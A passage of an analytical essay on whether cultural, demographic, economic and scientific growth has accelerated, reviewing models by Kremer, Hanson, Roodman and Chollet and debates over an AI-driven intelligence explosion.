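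The stasis may be less complete than it looks. At Jaljulia in Israel, late Acheulean toolmakers prepared their cores in several different ways, and some hand axes have a scar left by removing a carefully planned flake. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats such hand axes as evidence of cumulative culture before the end of the Lower Palaeolithic. But this variety dates from near the end of the Acheulean, so it doesn't show steady progress over the preceding million years.

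Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, built a simulation that can produce stasis, sudden bursts and sudden losses. Each member of a population has a small chance of making a "lucky leap", an invention that doesn't depend on existing tools. A fishing net might be one. The net then makes up to 20 related tools useful, such as weights to sink it, and people invent these much more quickly. They can also combine the new tool with older ones. The shape of the curve depends on which kinds of invention the simulation allows:

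| Sources of new tools | Average growth if nothing is lost |
|---|---|
| Lucky leaps only | linear |
| Lucky leaps and related tools | linear, but in bursts |
| Combinations of lucky-leap tools with each other | polynomial |
| Combinations that can include earlier combinations | exponential |
| Combinations that can open up a new set of tools, as a lucky leap does | sometimes faster than exponential |

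Growth is exponential in one run, where a fifth of all combinations are useful. Each lucky leap can combine with almost every tool people already have, so it enlarges the stock by about a fifth, however large the stock is.

Under a wide range of settings, random forgetting stops the growth at a ceiling that depends on population size. Losses can also be abrupt. If people forget how to make nets, they also lose net weights and every other tool that depended on nets. A change of climate can make many tools useless at once, and the damage is worst after a long stable period, when people have specialised in tools for a single environment.

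This shows that long stasis and sudden bursts can occur without changes in the brain or outside shocks. However, because the model can produce almost any curve from linear to faster than exponential, it is poor evidence for any particular one. Kolodny and colleagues also found that the same simulated history can look smooth or stepped depending on the length of time examined. Gingerich had the same problem with skulls.

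### Population size and lost skills in Tasmania

If random loss limits how complex technology can become, it should be more complex in larger populations. *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity* (Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues, 2016) notes that theories of cultural accumulation often cite population size or density, but that the driving forces are still "hotly debated".

The best-known case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia after the last glacial period. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older layers there but not in more recent ones. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills. Suppose each learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching or surpassing the best toolmaker of the previous generation. Among 4,000 learners, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%.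 Among 400 it is 33%, so the best available skill will usually decline, and later learners will copy a less skilled toolmaker. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* endorses Henrich's argument.

People might also have given up tools that were no longer worth making. Kolodny and colleagues suggest comparing tool losses in large and small populations. A changed environment should cause losses in both, while losses from random forgetting should be concentrated in small populations. Evidence from Tasmania alone can't show which explanation is right, because its people became isolated while the climate was also changing.

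Two other findings make a simple rule about population size less likely. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite research in which different factors governed the toolkits of hunter-gatherers and of small-scale food producers. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in time between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins lost the ability to make stone tools. This is weaker evidence about difficult skills, because the Oldowan was an early tradition of simple flakes and cores, and most of its techniques are simple enough to reinvent.

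The number of people who know a skill may matter more than the total population. In one of Kolodny's simulations, 10 people out of 100 know every tool and the other 90 know only half of them. This population keeps about as many tools as a population of fewer than 75 people who all have the same knowledge. Contact with other groups can increase the number of tools, and *Greater than the sum of its parts?* suggests that it could cause large bursts of innovation.

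A model in *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* makes population even more important. Its equation is

dc/dt = −λc + σξρ

where c is the amount of culture, λ is the rate of loss, ρ is population density, and σξ represents random innovations. New culture depends on the number of people and not on existing culture. At a steady density, c fluctuates around a fixed level, and doubling the density doubles that level. Sustained exponential growth in culture would then require exponential growth in population.

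### Individual ability and shared knowledge

Brain size and tool complexity have often changed at different times. Hominin brains grew quickly between about 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, but the most complex tools from before and after this growth differ by only one step. The two measures increased together for much of the last 600,000 years, so larger brains may have helped to start or speed up the accumulation of culture. Since the last glacial period, however, technology has advanced enormously while brains have stayed about the same size or shrunk, so larger brains can't account for the later accumulation.

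This makes tools a poor measure of individual intelligence. A person who learns an 18-step technique from others may be no more capable than someone who grew up with a six-step one. Ben-Dor and Barkai identify a related circularity in theories in which accumulated culture drove the growth of intelligence. Researchers measure accumulated culture from ancient technology, then use the growth of intelligence to explain the same technology.

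In online programming contests, a group's results can improve even though its members probably don't become more intelligent. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied 14 years of contests in which people could copy and modify each other's entries. Performance rose within each contest, and successful small changes to the leading entry outnumbered successful large departures from it by 16 to 1. Each entry borrowed from only a few others, but repeated copying combined ideas from many people. Programming is very different from making hand axes, so the contests show only that this mechanism can work, not that it improved stone tools.

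Tyler could accept all this, because he already counts networks of people and their tools as the intelligent system. But he could not then treat the growth of brains and tools as a single curve, because brain volume is a trait of individuals, a stock of techniques is shared by a population, and the two grow for different reasons. He would also have to explain why gains in knowledge would keep exceeding losses. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that in models of cumulative culture this happens when populations are large, dense and well connected, and that the models don't explain how populations came to be that way. They have a rival theory to defend, in which hunters killed off the largest animals and then needed better tools to catch smaller ones. Their objection also applies to the simple equation, because nothing in it keeps g above l.

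## World population and economic output

If knowledge builds up faster when more people contribute to it, and better tools and crops feed more people, world population should have grown at an accelerating rate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, reported in *Science* that it had. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the curve

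N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. This is hyperbolic growth with b very close to 1. The curve goes to infinity 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is Friday 13 November, and they called that date doomsday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster did not believe this literally and was using the equation to get attention.

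The three argued that most animal populations grow more slowly as their members compete for food and space, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might make each person more productive. They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. That claim relies on modern estimates of past world population, which none of those rulers had. But the singular date was 66 years away when they published it, so it doesn't simply reflect when they were writing, as dates derived from lists of milestones may.

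At the start of 2026 the equation gave 205 billion people. The actual number is about 8.3 billion. The economist Brad De Long's population table shows when the two separated (De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, took most of the table from earlier work and projected the figure for 2000):

| Year | Equation (billions) | De Long's table (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
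| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.29 |
| 1995 | 5.81 | 5.76 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.27 |

Population was ahead of the curve for decades. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987, and Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* plots newer data on the old curve, and population drops below it around 2000.

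The growth rate fell below the curve's prediction earlier, in the 1970s. The equation implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.8% a year in the early 1970s and 2.0% in the late 1970s. In De Long's table, actual growth was just under 2% in the early 1970s and 1.7% in the late 1970s. By then the population was so far above the curve that the curve took another two decades to catch up. Growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to an essay by the economist David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

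### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had only a loose explanation for their curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived it from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, that technology limits population. Suppose that output is

Y = A p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. At a given level of technology, more people means less output each. If population rises when income is above subsistence and falls when it is below, it settles where income equals subsistence, and p is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer suggests that land's share, 1 − α, is at most about a third. With that value, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.

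His second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast. The growth rate of A is then gp, where g is research productivity per person. Together, the two assumptions give

growth rate of p = (g / (1 − α)) p

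which is the hyperbolic law with b = 1. It applies only to populations that share ideas. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) with fewer people, and Kremer attributes this to its education and institutions, which let it use technology invented elsewhere.

Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods since one million BCE. For each extra billion people, yearly population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points, compared with the 0.55 or so that von Foerster's equation implies. Kremer's fit explains 92% of the variation, or 62% if long periods count for more than short ones. When he estimated the exponent b from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1970. He advises taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

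The data are rough, but random errors would tend to hide the relationship between large populations and fast growth. If someone underestimates the population in one year, growth from that year looks too fast, so low population appears to go with high growth. A more serious danger is that the compilers of the estimates already had a theory of growth. Kremer thinks the main compilers, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, believed that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, which differs from his own theory.

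He also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut several regions off from each other until after Columbus. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
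| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area: the Old World first, then the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers only 680 square kilometres, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Four regions would fall in the right order by luck 1 time in 24. This is decent support for the mechanism and doesn't depend on guesses about growth rates thousands of years ago. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of population from other differences, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, and the range for Tasmania's population density overlaps Australia's.

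Kremer also has an explanation for why doomsday isn't coming. If population takes time to catch up with technology, income gradually rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Better technology then no longer produces more people, which breaks one of the two links in his loop between population and technology. The recent slowdown in population growth therefore differs from earlier ones, which followed plagues and wars.

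### Hanson's three growth modes

Robin Hanson preferred to measure output, because wealth has grown faster than population for the past century or two. He doubted that growth had accelerated continuously. In his model, the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a long time and then switches to a much faster one.

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE. To join two growth modes with outputs x and y, he used the formula

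output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

in which a controls how sudden the change is. If a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. If a is very large, the economy switches at once to the larger one, and if a is close to 0, the change is very slow. His preferred fit is:

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became the larger part | Doublings of output | a at the start of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | – |
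| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson estimates that the world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He gets a third doubling time in that range by comparing growth under hunting with the growth of animal brains. In his illustration, the change becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

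Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for his curve, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The 1.7% probably refers to the logarithm of output. It can't refer to output itself, because the De Long series that Hanson uses for this period grows by 30% between 400 BCE and 600 CE, while a curve that doubles every 909 years more than doubles. If the 1.7% does refer to the logarithm, a typical error is a factor of about 1.4 when output is 100 million of Hanson's units. His curve may well fit better than the hyperbola, but it also has more parameters to adjust.

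The forecast of a doubling time of weeks is sensitive to the choice of formula. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error of 1.8% is almost the same as the first model's, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years. He prefers the first model partly because the 58-year mode has no obvious meaning. But when he used only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the twentieth century, the four-term sum was much more accurate. It predicted a 35-fold rise and his preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise, compared with 37-fold in his data.

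The timing is even more uncertain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2067 or 2075 when he counts doublings differently.

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time at the full industrial growth rate in Hanson's model. Roodman's Open Philanthropy essay puts world output at $74 trillion in 2019, twice its 2000 level, so that doubling took 19 years, at 3.7% a year. At the full industrial rate, output would have grown 11.6% a year and risen eightfold. Hanson's model doesn't predict growth that fast for this period, because in 2020 it is only halfway through a slow transition to the full rate. But its parameters still imply growth of about 5% in 2000 and 5.5% by 2020, enough to raise output 2.7-fold. World growth since 2000 has been slower than that, and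 it shows no sign of approaching a six-year doubling time.

In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looks for archaeological support for his model, which implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had instead believed in a sudden burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These finds are evidence against a sudden burst, but they don't favour his growth modes over a hyperbola, which is even smoother.

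### Roodman's random histories

Economists usually expect economic growth to stabilize. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) calls a forecast of 2.5% a year or less reasonable, because population growth should slow or stop by 2100 and poor countries will have less catching up to do. He wanted to compare this forecast with one based only on the long historical record.

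He used world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A smooth hyperbola can't represent the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so he added random shocks at every moment. Each shock changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth. In a sample of 20 simulated histories that began at the actual output of 10,000 BCE, output went to infinity before 3000 BCE in one and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others.

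Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output avoidable, but it didn't. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the fitted equation is correct, the chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

There is good evidence against Roodman's growth model. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data up to one date and simulated growth to the next. If the model were right, actual output should have landed evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile every time, and the last four values, all since 1990, were low in the range. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend and ordinary luck would explain, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

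The smooth version of Roodman's curve overestimates recent growth. On that curve, output is $500 trillion ten years before the explosion and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, a 61-fold increase that implies an exponent b of about 0.56. A hyperbola with that exponent and a singular date of 2047 should have been growing at 6.4% a year in 2019, well above the actual 3.7%. The growth rate in the equation depends on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has grown recently. Substituting the actual rate for g in the waiting-time formula, 1/(bg), gives about 49 years, which moves the singular date to the late 2060s.

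Roodman has a theoretical reason to take the model seriously anyway. In standard growth models, people reinvest output in machines and skills, but technology improves at a fixed, unexplained rate, which keeps growth steady. Roodman let people invest in technology as well. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of other inputs, and produces one unit of output. People invest enough to double both, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. In the next generation, both gain four units and reach six, so output is 6 × 6 = 36. If technology had stayed at one, output would only have doubled each generation.

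This shows that explosive growth follows from ordinary assumptions once technology depends on investment, but not that the real economy meets those assumptions. For example, new ideas take time to spread, and any delay keeps output from becoming infinite, though it still allows very fast growth. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could lead to collapse as well as explosion.

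### Output figures made from population figures

For most of history, the output data used by Hanson and Roodman and the population data used by von Foerster and Kremer are not separate evidence that growth accelerated, because the early output figures were derived from population. De Long estimated early output by multiplying Kremer's population figures by a guess at income per person. He had noticed that from the early nineteenth century until the Second World War, the world's income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. He assumed that this relationship held earlier and used population growth to estimate income per person back to one million BCE, so both parts of his output figures before 1820 come from population.

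Hanson took De Long's series and replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with newer population estimates. Roodman's first value, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Both estimate early output from population because, if Malthus was right, early improvements in technology gave the world more people but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011) examine this hypothesis in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, using differences in land between countries. Kremer assumes the same thing, so the output series can't test his model independently.

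In his series of world output, De Long multiplied income growth since 1800 by four because about three quarters of spending now goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist then. He calls this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. It raises the growth in world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold. Hanson used the adjusted series, so two of his nine or more industrial doublings come from the adjustment. The unadjusted series still shows acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses it and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

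The population figures are weak evidence. De Long found that most authorities agree closely, but warns that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct". One estimate of the population around 5000 BCE is eight times higher than the rest. McEvedy and Jones had Roman and Chinese censuses for some later dates, but wrote of their estimates for earlier dates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

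### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the early numbers are too poor to support a growth law. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also found that most of the newer archaeological data he examined, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates, didn't clearly show hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel argues that this could have been a single transition rather than the continuation of an older trend.

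A small error in the population estimates can remove the acceleration before modern times. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with much of Garfinkel's case, accepts that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would matter, and thinks the real error could be larger.

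| Population in year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With the higher figure, growth slowed after the year 1. Garfinkel also fitted the population series from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and got a b between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both exponential growth (b = 0) and hyperbolic growth. Even if the numbers were accurate, they wouldn't be enough to tell whether growth before the industrial revolution was exponential or hyperbolic.

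Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly arguing against b = 1, Kremer's value, when any b above 0 leads to a singular date. His own estimate for output is about 0.55. This corrects which value Garfinkel should argue against, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the range for b up to 1700 includes 0. Roodman's second and stronger reply is that claiming one curve fits better than another requires an explicit account of how random errors arise, which Garfinkel's comparison with separate jumps lacks. Kremer at least tested whether his errors behaved as his model required.

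Roodman agrees that growth may have sped up in episodes, because his own model failed to account for nineteenth-century growth. But he points out that growth in jumps could still lead to a singularity. Hanson expects output to double in weeks during the next growth mode, and another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to hours.

Christiano prefers continuous acceleration with a lot of noise. He says a model with three separate exponentials has about twice as many parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that it still fits the years after 1500 badly. He also suspects that people take the model seriously only because they have heard of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that this is the same kind of folklore as the numbers Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel answers that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers could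 clear land, keep draft animals and breed better crops, for example, while people who moved from place to place could accumulate very little. That is a plausible reason why farming societies grew faster than foraging ones, but it doesn't explain why the many differences between farming and industry would all have arisen within a few centuries.

No reasonable error in the data could explain all of the acceleration. If population had grown at 0.037% a year for the 190,000 years before farming, it would have multiplied by more than 10³⁰. Growth before farming must therefore have been far slower on average than growth after it, and modern growth is far faster than either, so the growth rate rose at least twice. Forecasting the date of a singularity also requires knowing the shape of the curve between those increases, where the data are worst.

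### What output measures

Economic output would be a doubtful measure of intelligence even if the historical record were perfect, because output can grow with population alone. A village that doubles in size without learning anything new still produces more. In De Long's unadjusted series, output rises about 20,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1990. Most of that increase comes from population, which grew about 1,300-fold, while income per person grew 15-fold.

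Hanson regards population as a reasonable proxy for people's overall abilities until recent times, because whatever people learned to do ended up supporting more of them. This reasoning supports using population to track technology, not individual intelligence. In the simplest form of Kremer's model, growth accelerates even though each person's chance of inventing something stays the same for a million years. A hyperbolic record of output is therefore compatible with no increase in individual ability.

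Output also rises when people find or accumulate more land, coal or machinery, even if their thinking doesn't improve. Garfinkel mentions that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the Old World's population growth after 1500. Farmers in the Americas had developed those crops long before, so part of that growth came from transporting them. Roodman notes that most growth models leave out energy and natural resources. Tim Tyler counts people and their machines as one intelligent system, so he could treat some of this capital as part of the system's intelligence. But he would still need to subtract the contribution of land and coal, and nobody has a data series that does so.

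### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. Kremer's loop broke because people stopped having more children as they got richer. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, people can turn output into more researchers by building them, which would restore the link between output and ideas. The cost of running a machine would take the place of subsistence income, and companies would keep adding machines as long as each one earned more than it cost.

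Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With land's share at a third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many workers. If each worker then adds to technology at less than an eighth of the old percentage rate, progress slows despite the larger workforce. If the rate falls by less than that, growth keeps accelerating. Garfinkel reports that with more recent data for one key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. The threshold also depends on how scarce resources are. If land and energy had a share of a half, a doubling of technology would support only four times as many workers, so ideas could get only half as much harder to find before growth stopped accelerating.

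In Ray Solomonoff's example, the researchers become faster instead of more numerous, so each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one took twice as much as the last, the doubling time would stay the same. The example also assumes that AI systems do all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never run more than ten times faster.

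An automated sector would also take time to affect the whole economy. Christiano imagines one that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. A reader's comment under the post quotes a separate model by Hanson, in which output grows by 45% a year with machine intelligence, doubling every 18 months. That is extremely fast by historical standards, but around 40 times slower than the two-week doubling time Hanson got by extending his growth modes.

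None of these calculations address whether resources would last. Roodman ran a version of his model in which economic activity uses up natural resources faster than the sun replenishes them. The economy took off about a thousand years earlier than in the version without resources, because nature provided an extra input. Then the resources ran down and output collapsed with them. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, and notes that people in the model can't respond by switching to cleaner energy.

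## Scientific papers, patents and discoveries

Counts of scientific papers and scientists track new ideas more directly than economic output does, because output also rises with land, coal and extra workers. These counts go back to the seventeenth century. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price published the best-known early ones around 1960. He found that the number of scientific journals founded since 1665 had grown about tenfold every fifty years, or doubled every 15 years, and that the number of scientists had grown at a similar rate.

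Price also estimated that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and each of them lives for 45 years after starting work, the total has doubled three times since the oldest living scientists began, so seven eighths of all scientists, or 87.5%, are alive. With steady growth at that rate, the share is the same at every date, so it doesn't show that the present is a special moment in history. Price expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, because exponential growth would eventually require more scientists than people.

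That ceiling has not appeared yet. Four large databases together put the growth of the scientific literature since the 1670s at 4.1% a year, a doubling time of 17.3 years, and an exponential fits the record better than an S-curve. Several exponentials fit better still:

| Period | Yearly growth in total papers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1882 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
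| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate rose, fell and rose again, and it was highest in the nineteenth century. If growth were hyperbolic, the rate would have kept rising.

Another way of counting does make growth look hyperbolic. Bornmann and Mutz counted the references in papers by the year the cited work was published. The growth rate roughly tripled twice, from under 1% a year before the mid-1700s to 2–3% up to the period between the world wars, and then to 8–9% up to 2010. But scientists mostly cite recent work, and papers that nobody cites any more drop out of the count. This undercounts older work, just as lists of milestones undercount older events, and it probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

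Patent counts have grown less steadily than paper counts. The US patent office granted about 45,000 patents in 1930 and 62,000 in 1980, a rise of less than 40% in fifty years, and then about 350,000 in 2019. This surge followed legal changes that made patents easier to obtain and defend, so part of it came from the new rules rather than from more inventions.

### Chollet's finite pool of discoveries

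François Chollet, who thinks that science advances at a steady pace, regards all these counts as measures of effort. He argues that the average scientist writes about as many papers as ever, so the number of papers mostly follows the number of scientists. The growth rates support his argument. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold in fifty years during the twentieth century, doubling every 15 years, and the literature has doubled every 14 years since 1952.

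In his view, understanding has grown much more slowly. He doubts that anyone understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and thinks those fifty years may have brought slightly less progress than the fifty before. When he wrote in 2012, computers were about a million times faster than in 1960, but he judged that knowledge of computer science was only a few times broader. He attributes this to the first people in a field making the big, easy discoveries and leaving the hard ones to their successors.

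Chollet illustrates this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, both drawn at random between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the set of remaining discoveries that has the greatest total impact and requires at most 100 points of effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

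The second researcher achieves 61% less than the first, but the third achieves only 21% less than the second. He describes this fall as exponential, but an exponential falls by the same percentage at every step. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to 801 times the square root of the number of researchers (801, 1,133 and 1,387). For a large pool, the model follows the same square-root law until about two thirds of the total impact is gone.

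This undermines his conclusion, because the square root of an exponential is another exponential with half the growth rate. If the number of researchers who have ever worked in the field doubles every 15 years, total impact doubles every 30 years, then levels off as the pool runs out. The model produces straight-line progress only briefly, as exponential growth gives way to levelling off. For exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress, total impact must rise with the logarithm of total effort, so that each equal step takes a fixed multiple of the effort the previous one took. Science may well work this way, but the simulation doesn't show that it does.

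In Chollet's model, progress stops because the pool of discoveries is finite. He acknowledges that with infinitely many discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. He answers the objection that new fields keep opening up, as computer science did, by assuming that the pool of possible new fields is also finite. Nobody knows how large either pool is, and scientists have guessed badly before. In 1894, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had already found the more important fundamental laws.

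Chollet then models an AI that does AI research and rewrites its own code. Each discovery is less important than the last by a constant factor. With a factor of 2, discoveries are worth 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to a ceiling of 2. The AI's speed depends on its total knowledge, so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero. But this result depends on how he relates speed to knowledge. If each discovery instead doubled the AI's speed, and importance fell by a factor of 1.5, the rate of progress would rise by a third with every discovery. The AI would then reach the ceiling quickly instead of slowing down on the way. Chollet accepts that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries. The model doesn't specify how far above human ability the ceiling is, which matters most for forecasting.

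He returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which argues that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time with only linear results. In an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he adds a mechanism he calls exponential friction. As the number of researchers grows, they spend more time communicating with each other, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the cheap experiments have already been done. He presents this as his intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

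In the same interview, he suggests that progress stays linear partly because people expect it to. If investment fell and progress slowed, some easier discoveries would remain, and somebody would step in to make them. If he is right that the pace of science depends on how much effort people choose to put in, science is a poorer guide to AI, because a sudden increase in cheap research labour could change that pace.

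### Replies from Yudkowsky and Crivello

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Chollet had written that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice because some part always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world GDP refutes this. He argued that people look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the economy didn't stop growing when it might have run out of wheat in 1200.

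GDP is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it doesn't show that scientific understanding has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent history of scientific understanding but disagrees about the cause, which he thinks is mostly bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. People communicate slowly, can't hold a whole field in their heads, and have to teach every new person from scratch. An AI that could copy what it knew would not have these problems.

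Yudkowsky's own guesses also allow for bottlenecks. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments, he would expect AI progress to speed up perhaps fifty times. He guesses that a thousandfold increase in processor speed alone would probably speed up current research by a factor of five at most. He and Chollet differ over how much of the gain bottlenecks would take away. Yudkowsky objects that Chollet shows that some bottlenecks exist and then assumes they are large enough to cancel the growth.

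In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the technology entrepreneur Florent Crivello says that civilisation has "already gone exponential". He cites world population, world output per person, and Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a year. On that calendar, agriculture begins 28 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and the industrial revolution 570 milliseconds before. Like Kurzweil's chart, the calendar is a list of milestones that ends in the present, and it has the same problems. Output per person is better evidence because it removes the effect of population, but it measures what people produce rather than what they understand.

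Crivello's more original argument is that civilisation moves roughly as fast as its fastest member. His example is Einstein, who found special relativity while working as a patent clerk, though many professors had more time and better libraries. If Crivello is right, adding many more researchers should help only a little, even if discoveries weren't getting harder. If ability follows a bell curve, for example, the best of 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 18,000 only about 4.0. This would explain the slow progress Chollet describes but still allow the intelligence explosion he rejects, because engineers might build minds outside the human range and then make a million copies of them.

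### How many researchers Moore's law takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the friction in several industries. They define research productivity by the equation

growth rate of output = research productivity × effective number of researchers

and estimate the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, productivity has fallen.

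Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip at regular intervals. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) puts the interval at about two years, or growth of 35% a year. That pace has held for decades, but they found that maintaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table sets both starting values to 1 and assumes forty years of steady doubling.

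| | Early 1970s | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | 18 |
| Yearly growth in transistor density | 35% | 35% |
| Growth per unit of researchers | 35% | 1.9% |
| Transistor density | 1 | about 1,000,000 |

In this example, chip density kept growing exponentially because companies expanded their research workforce by about 7.5% a year. If productivity fell only because chips were already dense, the figures imply that with a fixed number of researchers, density (x) would have followed the growth law dx/dt = kx^0.79, which lies between linear and exponential. It would have risen almost 700-fold in forty years instead of a millionfold.

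This counts against Yudkowsky's explanation. Chipmakers have bureaucracies too, but they compete hard, and rivals could easily undercut a company that wasted 17 of every 18 researchers. Bureaucracy may have slowed academic science without explaining much of what happened to chips.

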